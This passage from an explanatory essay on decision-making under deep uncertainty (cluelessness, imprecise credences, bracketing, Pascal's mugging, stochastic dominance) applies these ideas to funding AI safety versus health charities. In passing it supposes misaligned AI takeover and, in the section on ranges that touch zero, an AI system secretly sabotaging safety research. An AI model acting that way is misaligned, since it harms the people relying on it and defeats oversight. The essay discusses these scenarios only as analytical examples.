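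The unforeseeable effects cancel in expectation. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. The man should have equal credences in the two, so they contribute nothing to the difference in expected value, and he can decide by the effects he foresees. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

Complex cluelessness arises when someone has reasons to expect one option's unforeseen effects to be better, has different reasons to expect the other's to be better, and can't tell how to weigh them. Greaves's example is the distribution of malaria nets. Saving children changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't justify giving each side 50% just because they are inconclusive.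 The safety research has the same structure, since the evidence that it makes AI easier to control is unrelated to the evidence that it speeds up AI development. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

Greaves suggests that in complex cases it may be indeterminate which options are permissible. She thinks this fits people's unease better than the unanimity rule, which permits both options and so makes the choice look arbitrary but harmless. But she points out that choosing a job, having children and going to war have the same structure. Most people make such choices without feeling paralysed, so perhaps donors should be equally relaxed.

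### Nets, wishes and the long run

Mogensen draws the more radical conclusion that, under the unanimity rule, a donor who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. The first distributes bed nets, and the second spends about $7,500 on each treat for a critically ill child. Saving a life is better than granting a wish, other things being equal. But most of the difference in expected value comes from long-run effects, and the evidence about those is so weak that some reasonable probability function will assign the wish the higher expected value.

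Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, put illustrative numbers on this. Saving the child is worth 10 and granting the wish is worth 1. Future generations get −100 if humanity depletes its resources and 50 if it doesn't. The chance of depletion is 30% if the donor grants the wish and somewhere between 30% and 80% if she buys the nets. The wish is then worth

1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6

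and the nets are worth between −60 and 15, so neither option is better on every function.

The supplements have the same problem. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a one-in-10-trillion change in the chance of a good future matters as much as the lives of the 1,000 children. If the government can't rule out that the supplements lower that chance by more than this, then even the supplements no longer rank above doing nothing under the unanimity rule.

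Mogensen doubts that donors can avoid this problem by funding work that aims directly at the long run, because nobody has good evidence that such work achieves its aims or is likely to get any soon. He expects that the unanimity rule won't require donors to prefer such work, though he says this needs more study. He also admits he can't prove that reasonable credences must be spread widely enough for his argument to hold. He is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, but he knows of no decision theory that both supports them and takes the uncertainty seriously.

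### Outcomes nobody has thought of

The government in the example knew what it was uncertain about, but DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that real donors can't list all the outcomes that matter, because they have never thought of some and can describe others only coarsely. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers both an AI that fills the reachable universe with paperclips and one that leaves people 1% of it.

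DiGiovanni's example is AI control, research on preventing AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad goals. This work might make an AI takeover less likely, but it might also speed up AI development, make companies complacent, or contribute to an arms race that ends in war. DiGiovanni estimates how good each of several futures would be and how the work changes its probability, then varies the assumptions within ranges that seem reasonable. The table shows the effect on total value, in arbitrary units.

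| Assumption that varies | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
| A future under fairly benevolent humans is worth 2 units or 0.2, and one under AI is worth 0.7 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| The work lowers or raises the chance of AI takeover by half a percentage point | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| When the work prevents a takeover, benevolent humans always take charge, or do so only a fifth of the time | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

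In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) says the numbers are "pulled out of thin air", and the argument depends on there being no reason to prefer narrower ranges. DiGiovanni concludes that concern for everyone affected, however distant, gives no reason to prefer any option, including doing nothing, to any other, but adds that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects that people also face unawareness in ordinary decisions and aren't clueless about those. DiGiovanni replies that ordinary decisions usually come out the same however someone fills in the missing details, while decisions about the whole future don't. In August 2026, an online forum held a competition for critiques of the argument, and it drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). The judges, who included DiGiovanni and Mogensen, saw promise in the winning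 entries but didn't significantly change their minds.

### Two bets and a sure gain

Many philosophers and forecasters think it is a mistake to use ranges at all. Mogensen describes how the philosopher Adam Elga supports this view with two bets on a proposition H. Bet A pays $15 if H is false and loses $10 if it is true. Bet B pays $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5.

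Suppose a person's credence in H runs from 10% to 80%. Bet A is then worth between −$5 and $12.50, and bet B between −$7.50 and $10. The unanimity rule lets her refuse A and, a moment later, refuse B, so she can give up a sure $5. A person with a single credence would take at least one of the bets, because A is worth taking if her credence is below 60% and B is worth taking if it is above 40%.

The government could make the same mistake. Suppose a second programme, perhaps a limit on sales of AI chips, does best when the research does worst, so the two together always raise the chance of a good future by 1 in a million. That is worth 10 billion lives, but the unanimity rule lets the government turn down each programme when it comes up.

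A defender of ranges can answer that people should judge plans as well as single choices. Refusing both programmes is worse on every function than accepting both, so the government must not plan to refuse both. If it has already turned down the research, it must accept the chip limits. Kollin and colleagues adopt a planning rule of this kind from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. As with permissivism, the right choice then depends on earlier ones. The worst-case rule also avoids the loss if the government thinks ahead, because accepting the research ensures that it will later accept the chip limits.

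Insisting on a single credence also has a drawback. If the government puts 41% on the favourable end of its range, the research saves 500 million lives in expectation. At 39%, it loses 500 million lives in expectation. The advisers have no evidence that could distinguish 41% from 39%, yet a government with precise credences must act on the difference.

### Cancelling out and best guesses

Another reply keeps the single number on the grounds that unknown effects may cancel out when nobody knows whether they are good or bad, as they do for the man who helps the old woman. In the government's case, this would remove the effects that nobody has thought of, but people would still disagree about how much the research speeds up AI, so the range would still run from −2 to +3.

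DiGiovanni doubts that even the unknown effects cancel out. If the advisers discovered that safety research makes companies complacent, they might reasonably become more pessimistic about the effects they haven't discovered yet, but it is unclear by how much. A reader answered that if new discoveries show which way the estimates are biased, people should correct for the bias and carry on. DiGiovanni responded that the discoveries suggest corrections in several directions at once.

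The government could make an overall best guess. Gregory Lewis, a defender of precise credences, argues that forecasters do better than chance on hard political questions and that similar thinking should give somewhat useful guesses about which actions do good. If the best guess were +0.5 in a million, that would be enough to fund the research, since a weak signal is better than none. But political forecasters learn from their mistakes, and nobody has found out whether a guess about the whole future was right. The hypotheses people think of may also be a biased sample, for instance because people who want to act tend to notice reasons for acting.

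Lewis also thinks people make better decisions in practice when they use precise credences. DiGiovanni replies that this begs the question, because measuring "better" across many decisions requires a precise weighting of those decisions. That reply is less convincing for everyday choices, where people can often see which habits work, but nobody can see this for choices about the far future.

### Good enough in every model

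In 2022, Mogensen and David Thorstad defended robust satisficing, a rule that policy analysts use when they can't agree on probabilities. An analyst sets a standard for an acceptable result and looks for an option that meets it in as many plausible models as possible, rather than the best option in one model.

Suppose the government has six models, in which the research changes the chance of a good future by −2, −1, 0, +1, +2 and +3 in a million. If the standard is to avoid lowering that chance, the research meets it in four models and doing nothing meets it in all six. If the standard is to raise the chance by at least 1 in a million, the research meets it in three models and doing nothing meets it in none. The recommendation therefore depends on which standard the government sets.

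The method is more useful when options can be modified. The government might design a smaller programme that shares its most sensitive results only with safety teams and raises the chance by between 0.1 and 1 in a million. Because this programme helps on every model, it is better than doing nothing even under the unanimity rule. On the most optimistic model, however, it raises the chance by 2 in a million less than the original research would.

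Unawareness is a harder problem for robust satisficing, because an option that does well in six models may do badly in a seventh that nobody has built. DiGiovanni also objects to relying on rules of thumb, since someone who uses one to do good should explain why it is a reliable guide to the total consequences.

### Acting on the effects one can assess

Kollin and colleagues would let the government use what they call bracketing, which means setting aside the people for whom it can't tell which option is better and deciding by the effects on everyone else. In the donation example, setting aside future generations leaves a child's life worth 10 against a wish worth 1, so the donor buys the nets. The government likewise sets aside future generations and funds the supplements. It can't justify the research by counting only people alive today, because the research might also help or harm them.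 On the same range, with eight billion people at risk, the effect in expectation is between 16,000 deaths and 24,000 lives saved.

The simplest version of bracketing can lead a donor to choose an option that is certain to do less good. Suppose option X gives Ann 1 unit of well-being and gives 10 to either Ben or Cara, depending on an event whose probability is completely unknown. Option Y gives nothing to Ann and 20 to whichever of Ben and Cara would have received nothing under X. Whatever happens, Y produces 20 in total and X only 11. But it is unclear which option is better for Ben, or which is better for Cara, so a donor who sets them both aside chooses X because it is better for Ann.

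Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer to look for the largest groups for which the comparison is clear. All three people form such a group, so the donor chooses Y. But this version can still produce circular preferences, as the next table shows for two people and an event of unknown probability.

| Option | Event happens: first person, second person | Event doesn't happen: first person, second person |
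|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 2 | 2, 10 |
| Q | 1, 20 | 1, 2 |
| R | 0, 10 | 0, 20 |

The donor prefers P to Q, and Q to R, because only the comparison for the first person is clear. But R has a higher total than P in both cases, so she prefers R to P. Kollin and colleagues argue that careful planning prevents anyone from exploiting these circular preferences. They accept that bracketing favours near-term over long-term giving.

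Another drawback is that people who set aside the effects they can't assess may never learn more about them, as a commenter on *Bracketing cluelessness*, an online summary of the idea, points out. The government that funds only supplements won't learn how much safety research speeds up AI.

### Ranges that touch zero

Imprecise credences can also conflict with the rule against zero. (The range from −2 to +3 in a million does not, even though it includes 0, because it measures a change in probability, not a credence.) Suppose an official's credence that a widely used AI system is secretly sabotaging safety research ranges from 0 to 0.1%. One of her probability functions then assigns the claim a probability of 0, even though she hasn't ruled it out. The table shows what happens to three starting ranges when investigators report findings that are each 1,000 times more likely if the claim is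 true.

| Starting range | After one finding | After two findings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1% | 0 to about 50% | 0 to about 99.9% |
| Every number above 0 and below 1 | unchanged | unchanged |
| One in a million to 10% | about 0.1% to 99.1% | about 50% to 99.999% |

In the top row, the bottom of the range never changes. If the official follows the unanimity rule, she will never prefer a costly precaution against sabotage, because the precaution will always be worthless according to one function. This breaks the spirit of the rule against zero, and she makes the same decisions as she would with a credence of 0.

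She could technically follow the rule by excluding only 0 and 1. But her set would then contain every credence in between, however small, and evidence that multiplies all the odds by 1,000 would leave the set unchanged, no matter how much of it she received. For any precaution with a fixed cost and a limited benefit, some credence function in her set would still give sabotage too low a credence to justify the precaution.

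Unawareness creates a related difficulty, because nobody can give a credence to a specific possibility she has never thought of. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) makes this point about people who know their list of models is incomplete but don't know which models are missing, and so can't move probability to them. The official can put some credence on "something I haven't thought of", as Lindley's advice to keep a little in reserve suggests. But she can't say how likely any particular piece of evidence would be if that were true, so she can't update this credence by Bayes' theorem in the usual way.

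The range in the bottom row does allow her to learn. It widens after one finding, because the finding moves the higher credences sooner, and narrows after two. But someone who adopts a range because she can't justify one exact number then has to justify two endpoints. A critic can ask why she chose one in a million and 10% instead of one in a billion and 30%.

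## What each approach implies for AI priorities

However people represent their credences, they have to decide what to fund. Sceptics often dismiss work on AI risk as a Pascal's mugging. Defenders of the work often reply that it can't be one, because many experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at several per cent.

### Is work on AI risk a Pascal's mugging?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2026 that this reply relies on the wrong probability. Suppose God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make the coin land heads if you give him your wallet. You think he is almost certainly lying. He answers that this can't be a Pascal's mugging, because the chance that everyone goes to hell is 50%.

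Nobody should pay him. The 50% is only the baseline risk, and your decision depends on how much paying him would change that risk, which is very little. Similarly, a donor who knows that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% still knows very little about whether her gift would help prevent one.

Thornley still thinks work on AI risk passes the test. He argues that the outcome is unsettled and that almost anyone is at most about four steps away from the presidents and company heads who will shape it. That makes the chance of influencing them much better than the odds in the stranger's offer, but his argument isn't an estimate of that chance. A participant in a related online debate guessed that one person working on AI safety lowers the risk by 50 in a million or less, and considered this too small to build a career on. Another participant compared it to a lottery ticket with a 1 in 20,000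 chance of winning, which people would happily buy if the prize were large enough.

Gregory Lewis, in *Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian*, suggests that a chance of one in a million or more should not raise worries about Pascal's mugging, because people routinely guard against risks that small. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because of engine failure. Airlines still use planes that can fly on one engine, and pilots rehearse engine failures and plan for one before each take-off. Skipping one briefing would almost certainly do no harm, but nobody thinks careful pilots are being fooled. Engineers also inspect buildings whose chance of collapsing is perhaps one in a million per year.

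Large efforts pass Lewis's threshold of one in a million more clearly than small ones. By Kosonen's estimate, spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, which is above the threshold, but spending $3,500 lowers it by only about 1 in 30 billion. Lewis points out that any useful precaution looks negligible if it is divided finely enough. Crossing a road without looking carries perhaps an 8 in a million chance of injury, yet looking is a sensible habit. He therefore suggests that a precaution passes if there is at least one reasonable way to group it with others so that it reaches one in a million. This helps the donor of $3,500 if she may count other people's gifts along with her own.

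Aviation also differs from AI in its evidence, since engineers can count failed engines. One reader of Lewis's essay argues that even a one-in-a-trillion chance can justify action if it comes from a well-tested model, as it might for asteroid tracking. On this reader's view, a probability is Pascalian when little evidence supports it. Lewis replies that people should allow for weak evidence by lowering their estimates, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, and then take the lowered estimates at face value.

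The evidence is weakest on whether the work helps at all. Many people in AI safety think some respected projects in the field increase the danger, though they disagree about which ones, so the net effect is what matters. Another reader proposes treating an argument as a mugging if it supports the opposite action equally well. In that reader's example, advanced AI is extremely unlikely for the next 200 years, and safety research done now could just as easily speed up dangerous technology as make it safer. The problem there is that nobody knows which action would help, which would be true even if the danger were likely.

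### The $3,500 choice

A donor with $3,500 can save about one life with vitamin A supplements. To compare this with reducing the risk of extinction, she needs to estimate

expected lives saved = R × c × $3,500 × L

where R is the baseline risk, c is the share of that risk that each dollar removes, and L is the number of lives that depend on humanity's survival.

Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, works through an example about biotechnology with deliberately cautious inputs:

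1. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%.
2. Tarsney assumes that biotechnology accounts for a tenth of this, or 0.1%.
3. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 that $250 billion of spending on biosecurity would remove at least 1% of the extinction risk from biotechnology.
4. Each dollar therefore lowers the probability of extinction by 0.001 × 0.01 / (2.5 × 10¹¹) = 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.
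5. If 10 billion people live in each century for the next billion years, 10¹⁷ lives are at stake, and each dollar saves 4 lives in expectation.

On these figures, $3,500 saves 14,000 lives in expectation, although the chance that it prevents extinction is only about 1 in 7 trillion.

For AI, the tournament experts' median estimate of R is 3%. The share of the risk that a dollar removes, c, is harder to find. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that money can remove at most half of the risk and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. At his figure of $85,000 per person, US GDP is about $29 trillion, so c is 0.25 / (2.9 × 10¹³), or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁵. Jones chose these inputs to illustrate his model, and nobody has measured them. With L at 10¹⁷, the gift has a 9 in 10¹³ chance of preventing extinction and saves about 90,000 lives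 in expectation.

The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Chance that $3,500 prevents extinction | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 in 10¹³ | 90,000 |
| Risk of 0.38%, the superforecasters' median | 1 in 10¹³ | 11,000 |
| Risk of 5%, the AI researchers' median | 1.5 in 10¹² | 150,000 |
| $1 billion removes a hundredth of the risk, as Kosonen assumes | 1 in 10⁹ | 100 million |
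| Only the 8 billion people alive today count | 9 in 10¹³ | 0.007 |
| Humanity can expect four more centuries | 9 in 10¹³ | 0.04 |
| Survival leads to 10⁵² digital lives | 9 in 10¹³ | 9 × 10³⁹ |

The number of lives at stake changes the answer most, by more than forty orders of magnitude. The effect of a dollar changes it by a factor of about a thousand, and the baseline risk, which people argue about most, by a factor of only 13.

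By expected value, the donor should choose the AI gift if more than about 1.1 trillion lives depend on humanity's survival. At 10 billion lives per century, that is an expected future of about 11,000 years. This is much longer than Thorstad's more pessimistic models predict, but the argument doesn't require a billion years or any digital minds.

If she counts only people alive today, her choice depends on the effect of each dollar. On Jones's assumptions, her gift to AI research saves less than a hundredth of a life, so she should buy the supplements. On Kosonen's assumptions, the same gift saves about eight lives, so she should fund the research even though she gives future generations no weight.

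All figures in the table assume that the money never does harm. If 45% of its effect increased the risk and 55% reduced it, the net benefit would be a tenth as large. With 10¹⁷ lives at stake, the AI gift would still be better by a wide margin. If the harm were slightly more likely than the benefit, the expected result would be thousands of lives lost.

### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

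The calculation above matters only to someone who accepts expected value. Tarsney argues that a donor who rejects it may still have to choose the long shot, because she doesn't know how much value there is in everything her choice can't affect, such as past human and animal lives and any distant civilisations. As in the earlier example of the distant galaxy, this background uncertainty can make one option stochastically dominate another.

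*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) illustrates this with an option that kills one person with probability 50%, saves two with probability p, and otherwise does nothing. It has a higher expected value than doing nothing if p is above 25%. Considered alone, it doesn't stochastically dominate doing nothing, because it might kill someone. But if the donor is 95% sure that the value of the rest of the world lies within 500 lives of some central figure, with probabilities that fall off exponentially on both sides, the option does dominate doing nothing whenever p is above about 25.2%. Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance must therefore choose almost exactly as they would by maximizing expected value.

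The agreement weakens when the possible benefit is larger and less likely. If the option might save 2,000 people instead of two, expected value favours it once p is above 0.025%, but the option doesn't dominate doing nothing until p reaches about 0.3%, which is twelve times as high.

Tarsney proves that if the probabilities of extreme background values fall no faster than exponentially, the option with the higher expected value dominates once the background uncertainty is wide enough. But Tarsney also proves that for any given amount of background uncertainty, some probabilities are too small to make a long shot dominant, however large its prize.

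For a choice between a sure gain s and a p chance of an astronomical prize, the long shot dominates if roughly

p > s / W

where W is the spread of the background value, measured as the distance between its 25th and 75th percentiles. To see why, pick any total amount of value near the middle of the range. Saving one life lifts the world to that total only if the background falls less than one life short of it, which has a probability of roughly 1/W. The long shot lifts the world past the same total if it succeeds and the background falls short by any amount, which has a probability of about p/2. So when p is several times larger than 1/W, the long shot gives the better chance of reaching that total. If the tails are heavy enough, the same holds for every other total.

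In 2018 Tarsney thought it safe to put W at a billion lives or more, which makes the threshold for a sure gain of one life at most one in a billion. In his book, he argues for a much wider spread, because far more animals than people have lived and nobody knows whether their lives were good on average. He gives an average vertebrate at least one ten-thousandth the weight of a human. His later figures imply that W is around 10¹⁴ lives, which lowers the threshold to about 10⁻¹⁴.

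Tarsney then compares this threshold with how much $3,500 might reduce extinction risk. His cautious biotechnology figures give a reduction of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. Benjamin Todd's more hopeful estimate, that $100 billion would lower total extinction risk by one percentage point, gives 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Because survival doesn't guarantee a wonderful future, Tarsney divides both by a hundred. The first result, 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, is below the threshold, and the second, 3.5 × 10⁻¹², is above it. He thinks the long shot is probably the better choice, because even a 1% credence in Todd's estimate would raise its chance of success to 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

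The AI gift is an equally close call. With the same division by a hundred, Jones's inputs give about 9 × 10⁻¹⁵, slightly below the required value, and Kosonen's give 10⁻¹¹, about a thousand times that value. Whether a donor who accepts only stochastic dominance must fund AI research therefore depends on how effective the research is, as well as on how many fish have lived and how much a fish's life counts.

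The result also fails if the background probabilities follow a normal distribution, whose tails shrink faster than exponentially. If the background falls short of a total far enough into the lower tail, it almost certainly does so by less than one life. The supplements then give a better chance of reaching that total than the long shot does, so the long shot can't dominate. Tarsney answers that nobody should have such a distribution, because it would mean being enormously more confident in one huge negative total for the universe than in a total one unit lower, without evidence to separate them. He adds that cosmologists know of no upper limit on the size of the universe, which makes extreme totals much more likely than a normal distribution allows.

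The argument also assumes exact probabilities, so it doesn't help a donor who can't tell whether her gift does good or harm. The background value must be independent of the donor's choice and of whether the gamble succeeds. The donor must also care about the total value in the world, since someone who cares only about the difference she makes can ignore the fish.

A person who accepts only stochastic dominance can still refuse the most extreme demands. At any moment you might be carrying, without symptoms, a new disease that could wipe out humanity. If 10⁵² lives are at stake, maximizing expected value might require you to avoid restaurants and wear full protective equipment to work. The chance that these precautions save humanity is probably too small, given how burdensome they are, for them to dominate living normally, so stochastic dominance would allow you to go out to dinner.

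### The same choice under each approach

The table applies the main approaches to the $3,500 choice. It assumes a 3% baseline risk. Except under shrunken credences, it also assumes a future of 10¹⁷ lives if humanity survives. The middle column uses Jones's assumptions about what money achieves, and the last column uses Kosonen's. The table leaves out background uncertainty for now.

| Approach | $3,500 lowers the risk by 9 in 10¹³ | $3,500 lowers the risk by 1 in 10⁹ |
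|---|---|---|
| Expected value | AI research | AI research |
| Bounded utility of the lives the gift saves (k = 10 billion) | Supplements | AI research |
| Bounded utility of the world's total value (k = 10 billion) | Supplements | AI research |
| Tail trimming (1 in 10,000 off each end) | AI research | AI research |
| Ignoring any chance of making a difference below 1 in 10,000 | Supplements | Supplements |
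| Shrunken credences (20% extinction risk in every century) | Supplements | AI research |
| Imprecise credences, if the gift might do harm | No ranking | No ranking |

If the donor applies bounded utility to the lives she saves, saving one life has a utility of 10⁻¹⁰, while the AI gift's 9 in 10¹³ chance can't be worth more than 9 × 10⁻¹³. Saving the life is therefore worth at least 100 times as much as the AI gift. If she applies bounded utility to the world's total instead, the life she saves matters mainly if humanity later goes extinct. The 0.03 chance of extinction reduces the life's expected utility to 3 × 10⁻¹², about three times the value of the AI gift.

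Background uncertainty reverses that last result. A utility function that always rises with the world's total value must respect stochastic dominance, and 9 × 10⁻¹³ is well above the threshold of about 10⁻¹⁴. A donor with this bounded utility function and such wide uncertainty should therefore fund the AI research, provided survival would probably lead to the large future the table assumes.

Tail trimming gives the same recommendation as expected value because a 3% risk of extinction is much too large to trim. A donor who instead ignores small chances that her own gift will make a difference buys the supplements in both columns, unless she judges everyone's gifts together or sets her threshold for ignoring chances as low as Monton's.

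Under shrunken credences, the donor expects only four more centuries, or 40 billion lives. The gift is then worth 0.04 lives on Jones's assumptions and about 40 on Kosonen's. With a 0.1% credence in a million safe centuries, she would choose the AI research in the middle column too.

With imprecise credences, the unanimity rule permits either gift if some reasonable probability function says that the research does more harm than good.

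Only two of the seven approaches favor AI research in the middle column, but five do in the last. Better evidence about what safety work achieves could therefore settle the choice for people with different views about risk. A donor can find out, for instance, whether AI developers use the research she pays for and whether it also helps them build more dangerous systems. If the net effect is zero or harmful, every approach that ranks the two gifts favors the supplements.

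### Counting only people alive today

Governments can justify spending on AI safety without referring to 10¹⁷ future lives. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that democracies shouldn't base policy on such numbers. Many voters don't believe that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed, and a government that did believe it would have to impose extreme burdens on living people for minuscule reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley instead propose ordinary cost-benefit analysis, based on how much citizens would pay to reduce their own risk of death.

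They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

Spread evenly over the century, the combined risk of these disasters is about 1.85% per decade. If each would kill at least five billion of the world's nine billion people, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. AI alone accounts for a little over half of this risk. If most of the danger from AI comes in later decades, these estimates are too high for this decade.

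US agencies commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. By that standard, cutting everyone's risk of death by one in 10,000 is worth $1,000 per person, or about $340 billion across the US population. A government could justify spending that much on AI safety to achieve such a cut, even if it gave no weight to foreigners or future generations.

Jones builds a model to find how much a country should spend on reducing extinction risk from AI. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. In his main scenario, AI brings a one-off 1% risk of extinction ten years from now, and the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP in each of those ten years. That level falls to 8.3% if the risk is half as large and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of it, and rises to 29.5% if people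 also care about one future generation the size of the present population. Across 10 million simulations with varied inputs, the best level averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was very low or hard to reduce.

These percentages are too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. In the model, that spending removes two-thirds of the removable risk, or a third of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, this reduction is worth only about $33,000 per person. The model overstates the value of each dollar tenfold because it measures the value of life in single years of income but spending in ten-year blocks.

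With both in the same units, the best level of spending at a 1% risk is zero, because the first dollar brings only about 42 cents of benefit. Spending becomes worthwhile when the risk exceeds about 2.4%. The best level is just under 3% of GDP a year at a 3% risk and about 8% at a 5% risk. Jones's broad conclusion therefore holds for the researchers' median estimate of the risk but not for the 1% he uses.

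It could also hold at 1% if early spending achieves more than he assumes. If the first $1 billion removed a hundredth of a 1% risk, in line with Kosonen's assumption, it would lower everyone's chance of death by one in 10,000. That reduction would be worth $340 billion, as calculated above, or 340 times the spending. A government can therefore have good reason to fund a modest programme even if it doubts that spending several per cent of GDP would be worthwhile.

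*The Economics of p(doom)* reaches a similarly large figure by a different method. Even if the chances of failure in its formula are only 1% each, a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate the risk. This doesn't show that any particular research programme is worth that much, because no programme offers certain safety. The figure also depends on the assumption that AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year, which would give survivors an unusually rich future to protect.

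Cost-benefit analysis also doesn't show that a donor should prefer AI safety work to vitamin A supplements. With a 3% risk and Jones's assumptions about effectiveness, AI safety work costs about $480,000 per life saved, counting only people alive today, but in every country. That is a bargain for an agency willing to pay $10 million per life, but vitamin A supplements save a life for $3,500. The agency and the donor can agree on every probability and still reach different conclusions, because the agency is choosing among ways to protect its own citizens, while the donor can help people wherever it costs least.

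Some ways of protecting the distant future may also fail the government's test. Shulman and Thornley give the example of refuges that would help civilisation recover after a disaster but do little for most people alive today. They think governments should fund these only if citizens are willing to pay for them, and that advocates should try to increase that willingness. They expect a policy based on cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk almost as much as one that gave future generations overwhelming weight. Their expectation is more plausible for disasters that would kill billions of people soon than for a gradual, permanent loss of human control in which few people die, because a calculation based on deaths gives such a loss almost no weight.
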